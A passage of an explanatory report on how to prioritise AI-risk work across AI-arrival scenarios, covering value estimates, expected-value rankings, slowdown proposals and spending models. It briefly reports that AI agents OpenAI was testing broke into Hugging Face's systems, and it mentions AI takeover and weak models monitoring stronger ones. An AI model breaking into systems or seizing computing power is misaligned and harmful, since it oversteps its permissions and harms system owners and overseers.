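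Will's estimates are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he gives some weight to the view that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. But only the ratio between each person's estimates matters for choosing between scenarios. Mia estimates that the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario (0.27/0.21), and Will estimates that it is worth about 1.54 times as much (0.068/0.044).

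Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. The 2027 scenario offers more leverage only if the researcher could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 points on Will's.

The levels do matter when choosing between the two kinds of impact. If S is 0.80 in 2035, then on Mia's figures raising V by 0.01 is worth about three times as much as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point. On Will's figures, it is worth about twelve times as much. Preventing a takeover achieves less if the future is likely to be disappointing anyway, and there is also more room to improve that future.

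### Which scenario suits which kind of work

Whether a person can pass the threshold depends on what they can contribute. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can plausibly pass it, and advises them to focus on early scenarios, where it expects skilled people to be scarcer than money.

The paper advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because by then they will have had time to build organisations and perhaps to hire AI workers. For both groups together, it suggests that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years.

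An invented example shows how the two can reach different answers. Set the risk reduction a researcher could achieve in the 2035 scenario at 1, and suppose they could achieve 1.6 in 2027 and 0.5 in 2045. Suppose a funder could achieve 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Multiplying by V, with Mia's corrected value for 2045, gives the following leverage relative to 2035:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Mia's values | 1.24 | 1 | 0.29 |
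| Researcher, Will's values | 1.04 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Funder, Mia's values | 0.62 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Funder, Will's values | 0.52 | 1 | 0.57 |

The researcher's advantage in the early scenario is small on Will's figures, and it is shrinking. When the note came out in January 2026, people had almost two years to act in the 2027 scenario. By late 2026 they had little more than one, and a researcher who still had to change jobs or raise money had less.

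Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on long timelines, such as 2045, mainly because a takeover becomes less likely with more time. More people will have worked on preventing one, and takeoff will probably be slower. A slower takeoff helps because many safety methods use weaker but trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which is harder when capabilities jump quickly. However, AI that arrives later may come from a method that is harder to make safe, whereas current systems learn from human writing and so absorb a good deal about human values.

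This recommendation is weak for anyone who thinks a takeover is unlikely. If S is 0.70 in 2027 and 0.90 in 2045, the late scenario's advantage is 29%. But if S is 0.95 in 2027, the advantage cannot exceed about 5%, because S cannot exceed 1. The amount a person can improve the future may differ between the two scenarios by far more than 5%. Forethought is unsure which scenario allows larger improvements, because understanding and resources grow with time while influence over the leading AI projects probably shrinks. Someone who already advises a leading AI company may well have more trajectory impact if AI arrives early.

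### Which guesses drive the result

The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. They had expected the future to be worth more the later AI arrived, but changed their minds while making the estimates. Checking the inputs one at a time shows why the result could change so easily.

| Factor | 2035 relative to 2027, Mia | 2035 relative to 2027, Will |
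|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Other catastrophes | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Values | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Reflection and compromise | 1.10 | 1.21 |

Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two rows. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 future on Mia's figures, and 6% more on Will's. The chances in these rows are also the hardest to estimate. Mia says her numbers in both rows are guesses she cannot fully explain, and Will is especially unsure about reflection and compromise. If Mia raised her 2027 figures in these rows from 57% to 65% and from 50% to 58%, the 2027 future would be worth slightly more than the 2035 one.

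Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the table's row for it adds only 5 to 8% to the advantage of 2035. Concentrated power also affects the row on values. A world run by 100 people would pass the first test, which counts only groups of fewer than 20, but it would be less likely than a democracy to include enough people with good values. The estimate does not separate this effect from other reasons for worse values, so the table doesn't show how much of the result depends on concentrated power overall.

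The estimates for 2045 depend heavily on China. Mia gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, and puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if it does. She gives the United States an 85%, 55% and 35% chance of such a lead, and puts the risk of a coup if it has one at 22%, 10% and 7%. The total risk for 2027 is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes, matching her table. The same calculation gives 80% for 2035 and 73% for 2045, close to her 75%.

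If China's chance of a decisive lead stayed at 10% and nothing else in this sum changed, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from 76% to 90% to 93%. The 2035 future would still be worth about 1.6 times as much as the 2045 one, because Mia's estimates for values and for reflection also fall after 2035. Some of that fall is also due to China. If all of it were, holding China's chance at 10% would keep both estimates at their 2035 levels, and the 2035 and 2045 futures would each be worth about 0.31. But Mia also worries that, on long timelines, AI-generated ideas will change people's values in ways they would not endorse, so China probably explains only part of the difference.

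Forethought gives reasons to expect China to catch up. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and it may be better at expanding factories quickly, which would matter more if chip production drives a later takeoff. The American lead could therefore shrink, but this does not establish that China's chance of a decisive lead will rise to 50%. The effect on values is also uncertain. Will thinks the best ideas are more likely to win in an open society, but he also considers whether only strong state control of information could protect people from extremely persuasive AI-generated ideas.

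The assumption that only a near-best future has much value matters even more. If a future that fails one of the tests is instead worth a tenth as much as a near-best one, the 2035 future is worth 1.19 times as much as the 2027 one on Mia's figures and 1.15 times on Will's. If a failed future is worth three-tenths as much, the ratios fall to 1.09 and 1.05. Someone who thinks an imperfect future could still be fairly good should therefore choose between the two scenarios mainly by where they can reduce the risk of takeover more.

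## Combining probability and impact into a ranking

To rank the actions, a planner only has to multiply each action's estimated impact in each scenario by that scenario's probability, then add up the results. The ranking can still mislead if it depends on a single guess or if the planner has counted something twice.

### Whether to take a master's degree

The estimate that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 comes from Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Levin uses it to decide whether someone should take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. In his example, the degree makes graduates 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and makes no difference after that.

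If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work in January 2027 and getting a degree first are equally valuable. Starting work gives someone seven years to contribute, while getting the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the impact, which also comes to seven. When Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree has slightly more expected impact.

Levin then replaces arrival dates with "decision importance", meaning the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions come before transformative AI and others after, such as how to use its abilities. Levin largely follows Ryan Greenblatt, who gives roughly a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028. Yet Greenblatt puts only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, and 40% after 2036.

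If a person's impact in each period is proportional to its decision importance, someone who skips the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 by the end of 2036. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 and scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. The degree still wins, but this leaves out leverage, which Levin adds by multiplying:

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
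| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Levin calls the bottom row a DIAL distribution, short for Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage. The score for skipping the degree is now 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the score for taking it is still 63. Taking it scores lower because the student would spend the two most valuable years in class.

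Levin admits that the multipliers are crude and may be "totally wrong", and he thinks the arguments for more extreme multipliers are about as good as those for milder ones. But this decision does not require accurate multipliers. If m is the leverage of work before 2029 relative to work in 2029–36, skipping the degree is better when 15m + 45 > 63, or m > 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect by then.

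The verdict is more sensitive to how many important decisions the student would miss. People will have made some of the decisions in the first 15% before the course starts. If only 9 of those 15 points fall during the course, m has to be above 2. The verdict also depends on the size of the benefit. If m is 3 and all 15 points fall during the course, the degree would have to double a person's yearly impact to be worth taking.

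### Four actions compared

Levin's method works well for choosing between doing the same kind of work now and doing it better later, because the same weights apply to both options. Comparing different kinds of action requires a separate value for each action in each scenario. The invented values below represent how much each action improves the world for the same effort, on a common scale.

| Action | Early | Middle | Late |
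|---|---|---|---|
| Founding an AI company | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Advocating rights for digital minds | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Shaping the rules for outer space | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| An action insensitive to pace | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The company does best in the middle scenario, where it has had time to grow but newer companies have not overtaken it. The space rules do best in the late scenario because they take a long time to negotiate.

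The pace-insensitive action might be, for example, campaigning for a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year, and argues that a stronger centre would help the government deal with various AI risks even if AI never fully automates AI research.

With the equal mix of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, advocating rights for digital minds has an expected value of 0.19 × 2 + 0.415 × 5 + 0.395 × 3 = 3.64.

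| Forecast | AI company | Digital minds | Space rules | Pace-insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 3.64 | **3.68** | 2.92 | 3.40 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 3.30 | 3.60 | **3.90** | 3.40 |
| Equal mix | 3.47 | **3.64** | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| Test case, November 2026 | 2.82 | 3.16 | 2.34 | **3.40** |

Digital minds rank first when the scenarios are weighted equally, but they are not the best choice in any single scenario. The pace-insensitive action is best in the early scenario, the company in the middle one and space rules in the late one. Someone who picked one scenario and chose the best action for it would therefore never choose digital minds.

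Space rules rank first on Ord's forecast and last on the other two individual forecasts. An action's expected value on a mix of forecasts is the weighted average of its expected values on each, so in a mix of Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, space rules rank first only if Ord's gets more than about 72% of the weight.

### Break-even probabilities with three scenarios

The company is worth one unit more than digital minds in the middle scenario and one unit less in each of the others. It is therefore the better choice only if the middle scenario has a probability above 50%, in which case it also beats the other two actions. Kokotajlo gives that scenario a probability of 48%, so the company and digital minds are almost equal on his figures.

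Usually a break-even probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. To compare space rules with digital minds, keep the ratio of early to middle at 19 to 41.5, as in the equal mix. If AI doesn't arrive late, digital minds are then worth 4.06 on average and space rules 2.37, a gap of 1.69. If AI does arrive late, space rules are worth 2 more. So

Break-even probability of the late scenario = 1.69 / (1.69 + 2) ≈ 46%

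The equal mix gives the late scenario a probability of 39.5%, so space rules rank just below first place. The break-even probability is 45% using the ratio in Kokotajlo's forecast and 47% using the ratio in Ord's, so the choice of ratio hardly affects this comparison.

The choice between digital minds and the pace-insensitive action depends mainly on the probability of the early scenario. If the middle scenario is twice as likely as the late one, roughly as in the test case, the two actions break even when the early scenario has a probability of 40%. The test case gives the early scenario 50%, which favours the pace-insensitive action. But a 30% chance of a long slowdown would lower the early scenario's probability to 35% and put digital minds ahead again. For this choice, a planner should think harder about whether governments and companies will slow AI down than about whether Ord or Kokotajlo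 is the better forecaster.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

Multiplying the scenario probabilities by the leverage figures in Levin's post before using the table of values would count leverage twice, because the value of 2 for digital minds in the early scenario already reflects how much an advocate can achieve there. Multiplying the equal mix by 3, 1 and 1/3 and rescaling raises the early scenario's weight from 19% to 51%. The score for digital minds then falls to 3.23, and the pace-insensitive action wrongly ranks first at 3.4.

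Leverage weights belong in a calculation only if the values don't already include leverage. Levin's 40% doesn't, because it compares a graduate with the same person without a degree in the same year. Some double counting is still possible. If someone considers the decisions before 2029 important partly because few people are working on them, the 15% already includes some of the leverage.

Another easy mistake is to compare one action's best scenario with another action's average. On the equal mix, the company averages 3.47 and the pace-insensitive action 3.4, so the company's advantage is 0.07. A founder may instead use the company's value in the middle scenario, which is 6, and put the advantage at 2.6. People tend to make this mistake with their own project because they have planned it around the scenario where it succeeds.

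Two decimal places help readers check the sums, but they make the ranking look more certain than it is. On the equal mix, all four actions are worth between 3.40 and 3.64. If the digital minds campaign is worth 4 in the middle scenario instead of 5, its overall value falls to about 3.2 and it comes last. Nobody can estimate the value of such a campaign to within 20%, so a planner should treat the four actions as tied. The planner could then choose by personal fit, or try to improve the estimates for the middle scenario, which has the most weight.

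### Actions that change the pace

The table assumes that none of the four actions changes when transformative AI arrives. If an action does, its expected value has another part:

Gain = sum of (new probability × value the action adds) + sum of (change in probability × value of the world without the action)

For Action A in the earlier two-scenario example, the first sum is 3.79 and the second is 0.01 × 80 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.2. Together they give a gain of 3.59, as before.

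The second sum matters most for efforts to slow AI down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

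The signatories want government help because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone slowed down.

#### How far a slowdown would shift the probabilities

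A measure that sounds large may delay AI very little. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but continued smaller research projects. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay.

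Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid rise in capabilities by a year.

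A delay shifts probability from earlier scenarios to later ones. In the equal mix, the early scenario has a 19% chance. If this is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, a one-year delay moves 9.5 percentage points from the early scenario to the middle one. The middle scenario's 41.5% covers eight years, so the same delay moves about 5.2 points from it to the late scenario.

Each world can be valued by multiplying Forethought's estimate of how good the future would be without a takeover by the chance of avoiding one. This example assumes that chance is 70% in the early scenario, 80% in the middle one and 90% in the late one. If the middle world is worth 100, then on Mia's figures (with her corrected value for 2045) the early world is worth 68 and the late world 65. A one-year delay makes early arrival less likely, which gains 0.095 × 32 ≈ 3.0, and makes late arrival more likely, which loses 0.052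 × 35 ≈ 1.8. The net gain is about 1.2 on Mia's figures and about 2.6 on Will's.

These results depend heavily on the forecast. Using Mia's figures with Ord's forecast, the same delay is worth only about 0.1, compared with about 6.6 in the test case, because Ord gives early arrival such a small chance. Two people with the same values and view of the risks can therefore disagree about whether slowing AI is worth much effort.

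#### What the extra time would be used for

The calculation treats a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown the same as a delay caused by difficult research, but their effects could differ greatly. If companies used the extra year to raise the chance of avoiding a takeover in the middle scenario from 80% to 82%, that would add about 1.1, nearly as much as the delay itself adds.

Amodei's main argument for slowing AI progress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a great deal from studying current models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He changed his mind because progress sped up and because, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries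 that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which pausing AI development early usually reduces risk more than waiting for more capable models to study. A one-month pause at the start of its scenario cuts cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk over time, by 0.117. Later pauses cut it less, and from about month 16 a pause increases it, because people then spend the pause exposed to a model that is already dangerous. If companies use the pause to move computing power into safety research, a one-month pause at the start cuts the hazard by 0.255. Waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, so the result does not settle when to slow down.

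People who are more pessimistic than Amodei want a much longer delay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent a takeover, and would use it to set up longer-lasting rules. For someone who expects AI to take over whether it arrives in 2028 or 2029, a one-year delay achieves almost nothing unless it leads to a longer one.

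#### Objections to slowing down

A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. The calculation above largely leaves out these delayed benefits, because Forethought's estimates are about the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should subtract more for each year of delay.

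IFP thinks companies could avoid much of this loss by moving people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and useful applications of existing AI. Under its version of pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This approach would protect the benefits better than a general pause but gain less time.

Another objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on computing power would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, a gap shorter than a one-year American delay, but much of China's progress comes from following American work. Without that work, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slow down, their Chinese rivals have fewer new ideas and models to learn from.

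Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This answers the objection well for a delay of about a year, but less well for the many years Lifland wants. He agrees that a slowdown that long probably needs a deal with China.

#### Building the tools without using them yet

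The letter is easier to defend than an immediate slowdown because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow AI down. As an invented example, suppose slowing AI would be worth 4 in 30% of possible futures and −2 in the other 70%. Slowing it in every future has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2. Having the ability to slow it, and using that ability only when it helps, has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, minus the cost of developing it.

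Governments will sometimes misjudge whether slowing AI progress would help. If they also used the tools in half of the futures where slowing does harm, the value would fall to 0.5. It would reach zero if they made this mistake in about 86% of those futures. An advocate can take credit for only a small part of the tools' value. A campaign that raises the chance that the tools exist by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

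Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the letter but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. IFP also worries about misuse, but points out that unprepared governments may react to an AI crisis with cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. If so, the tools are worth more than the example suggests, because in some futures they would replace a bad slowdown.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, thinks the letter is too mild. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes him as saying that if engineers disagreed as much about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it immediately. Zvi shares much of his concern but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

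## Deciding what must start now and what can wait

A lower-ranked action may need to start before the top-ranked one if it is possible only this year and the top-ranked one would do just as much good starting next year. Whether an action must start now depends on its lead time (how long it takes to have its effect), on whether the opportunity will close, and on whether other people or AI systems could do the work better later.

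### Why risks that may come early get priority

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people trying to prevent human extinction and similar disasters should, other things being equal, work early and focus on risks that might come early. Only people working today can prepare for a risk that arrives in five years, while many others will have a chance to prepare for one that arrives in fifty.

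His model compares an extra unit of safety work aimed at human-level AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years of 2015) with one aimed at human-level AI that arrives "later" (20 to 70 years after 2015). The value of the extra unit is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that this unit solves it.

Nobody knows how hard the problem is, and this affects how much an extra unit helps. Suppose it might take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds a third to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds a third, but takes 100 times as much work. An extra unit is therefore worth less the more work other people will do. Cotton-Barratt also allows for nearsightedness, since people working long before AI arrives are less likely to choose useful projects. This gives

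Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, but by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

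This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger for good. The value of a unit of work then depends on how likely the problem is and how much work people have already done on it, because one unit is a bigger percentage of a small field. The median guess was that people had done about three times as much work on the later problem, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Under this model, work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

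Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that people preparing for AI in the distant future should mainly try to bring more attention and researchers into the field, while people preparing for AI that comes soon should work on the problem directly. He added that the second group may have to guess what kind of AI it will be, because a solution that covers every kind would take too long.

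The figure of 3.3 is very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest guess for each factor gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that the figure also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work, for example, the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable.

In the 2015 estimate, "soon" ended in 2035, near the end of what is now the middle scenario. In the equal mix of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, the early and middle scenarios together are about 1.5 times as likely as the late one, up from 0.22 times in 2015. The formula is now more useful for comparing the early scenario with the middle one. The early scenario is 0.46 times as likely as the middle one. If the field has always grown by 25% a year and continues to, it will have done about three times as much work by the end of 2032 as by the end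 of 2027. Keeping the old guess of 1.5 for relevance, direct work on the early scenario is worth 0.46 × 1.5 × 3 ≈ 2.1 times as much as direct work on the middle one, provided that it can finish in time.

### Five hundred people and two dates

Even a group whose size never changes should often prepare for the earlier possible arrival date of transformative AI first. Suppose 500 people are the only ones who will ever work on making transformative AI safe. In 2023 they think it will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal odds, and they want to put the same total effort into preparing for each date.

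To give both problems the same total amount of work, all 500 people have to work on the 2033 problem for the first ten years and on the 2043 problem for the next ten, which gives each 5,000 person-years. If the group split in half instead, each problem would get 2,500 person-years by 2033. If AI had not arrived by then, all 500 would spend ten more years on the 2043 problem, bringing its total to 7,500. A group starting in 2027 could not make the totals equal, because it would have only six years before 2033.

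Giving both dates the same total amount of work is best if each doubling of work does the same amount of good and the two dates are equally likely. More generally, if the probability of 2033 is p, the share of the group that should work on that date during the first ten years is 2p, or everyone if p is above 50%. A 20% chance of the early date would put 40% of the group on it. The example assumes that work on one date is useless for the other. If work for the early date also helped with the later one, the case for doing it first would be stronger.

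The argument fails for tasks that need many years. If a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate, ratify and put into practice, the group cannot begin in 2033 and have it ready by 2043, however many people it assigns. Some people have to start on the treaty while the others work on 2033. Moving 50 of the 500 to the treaty reduces the work on 2033 by 10%, which loses only about 15% of the benefit that doubling that work would add. The group therefore loses little by starting a few slow tasks early, and it can leave until later anything that more people could finish quickly.

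### When a long project is worth the risk

Toby Ord objects to the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview posted in August 2026, he accepts that the risk of AI coming too soon may reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth, as with his book, or even by half. But a project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative would still do 5 or 50 times as much after losing half its value.

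The forecasts show how much better a long project has to be than a quick alternative that is sure to finish in time. "Needed advantage" is the good the long project must do if it finishes in time, divided by the good the quick one would do. The table assumes that the long project is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before it is ready, and that the probability of the middle scenario is spread evenly over its eight years.

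| Project ready by the end of | Chance of being in time, equal mix | Needed advantage | Chance of being in time, test case | Needed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 81% | 1.2 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2032 | 60% | 1.7 | 34% | 3.0 |
| 2036 | 40% | 2.5 | 17% | 5.9 |

Even in the test case, which gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, a ten-year project needs to do only about six times as much good. Ord's argument therefore holds for any project that would really do at least ten times as much.

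It is harder to know which projects have one. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also points to AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. But both examples are successes, and someone deciding whether to start a project also has to account for the chance of failure. If one such project in 20 does 100 times as much good as the alternative and the rest do none, the average project does 5 times as much good. In the test case, that is enough for a project finishing in 2032 but slightly too little for one finishing in 2036.

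Some work has to be ready sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that leading AI developers have an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place if very capable AI arrived before the end of the decade. A planner can apply the same idea to a long project by dividing it into stages that are useful on their own. For instance, a training programme can produce some trained officials every year.

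### What to leave to future AI

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do the work better than people can. AI companies are already relying on this. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, says every major company plans to use AI to work out how to make very powerful AI safe.

Some people think everything else can wait as well, except alignment, which means making sure that AI systems have the goals people want. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and no other preparation will matter, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems.

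*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that some problems can wait. It gives the example of nanotechnology, which is likely to come late in a period of very fast progress, when much better AI will be available to help. Preparing for it now therefore has limited value, though it would be useful for a few people to become experts. The paper also describes several kinds of problem that people cannot safely leave until later.

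**Problems that come early.** AI that can manipulate public debate may arrive before AI that can help governments deal with it. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. People could not count on later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Sometimes people can postpone a problem instead, for example by agreeing not to send probes beyond the Solar System until they have had time to think about how to settle other star systems.

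**Precedents.** A rule may affect events long after it becomes hard to change. The norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could influence how many armed drones they build later. If advocates wait for better AI to design the ideal rule, a worse one may already be well established by then.

Negotiating treaties and creating new institutions take a long time, and superintelligence may not make them much faster. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so today's elections and appointments can determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives. Those people may not have time to learn the background once progress speeds up, so they will rely on what they already know.

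**Some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win.** The United States and China could each promise that, if they develop superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country that is unsure of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of resources rises with their square root, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once a country has won, however, giving up 20% would reduce the value of its resources from 1 to 0.89.

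The winner would therefore have a reason to break the promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that making such commitments credible is very hard, although AI might help. An early agreement is useful only if it includes something that will still constrain the winner, such as shared control of important equipment.

Some agreements may become easier later. Ord thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence once existing AI makes the danger obvious to their leaders. Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different agreements. Countries have the best chance of agreeing how to share the gains before they know who will get them, but they may need to see a common danger before they accept limits that require sacrifices.

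Even when AI will do most of the work, people can prepare so that it can help sooner. They can collect the data it will need, or change procurement rules so that civil servants can use the best models. In a period of very fast progress, getting this help a few months earlier could determine whether a problem is solved in time.

Safety research is hard to time because there are reasons both to wait and to start early. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, stronger AI can make later research more productive, and later findings have less time to become outdated, but early findings protect people during more of AI's development. A planner should therefore delay only research that better models would make much more productive, and do research now if it would make the models of the next year or two safer.

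### How quickly to spend money

Unlike working hours, money can earn a return until it is spent. A donor can pay for safety research now or invest the money and pay for more later. But if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives first, the donor may have missed the chance to help.

Michael Dickens, a researcher who studies when donors should give, built a simple model of this choice. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

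How fast donors should spend their capital depends on the median forecast for when AGI will arrive. If the median is around 2050, they should spend about 3% a year in the decades near that date. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI has not arrived.

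These rates are fairly low partly because the donors value any money left over. In an earlier version of the model, where they cared only about preventing extinction, they spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions all of it. So two donors with the same forecast may be right to spend at different rates. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly, but in practice a donor may have to wait years for new researchers.

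#### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model in which a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well and places no value on leftover money.

Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. Both become less useful over time, as methods change and new companies take the lead, and influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The amount of money changes as follows:

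Change in money = investment returns − spending on research − spending on influence

The goal is to maximise

Sum over years of (chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well, given how prepared the world is)

with a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Returns to spending diminish quickly. Doubling a year's research spending increases the amount of research it produces by only 23%, and for influence the figure is 15%.

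The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when the world is very unprepared, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year, were roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
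| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is far away, the funder should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, there is no time to save, so the funder should spend quickly. The rates for hard problems are approximate, and the post's figures for them vary by a few percentage points.

The best schedule usually does 5 to 15% better, in relative terms, than spending only the investment returns, so a 30% chance of success would rise to between 31.5% and 34.5%. A funder who already spends only the returns therefore has less to gain from the best schedule than you might expect from the wide range of spending rates.

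The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. In November 2022 he added results that treat nearly all of them as uncertain. In these results, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These figures are a better guide for someone unsure about the inputs than the 35% in the table, which assumes a hard problem and a median date of 2030.

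#### Trammell's criticism

The economist Philip Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget for AI safety. But most donors control only part of it, and other donors may react to what they do. For example, if one foundation spends more, another may decide to save. Trammell therefore models the decision as a game between several donors, which is partly why his conclusions differ.

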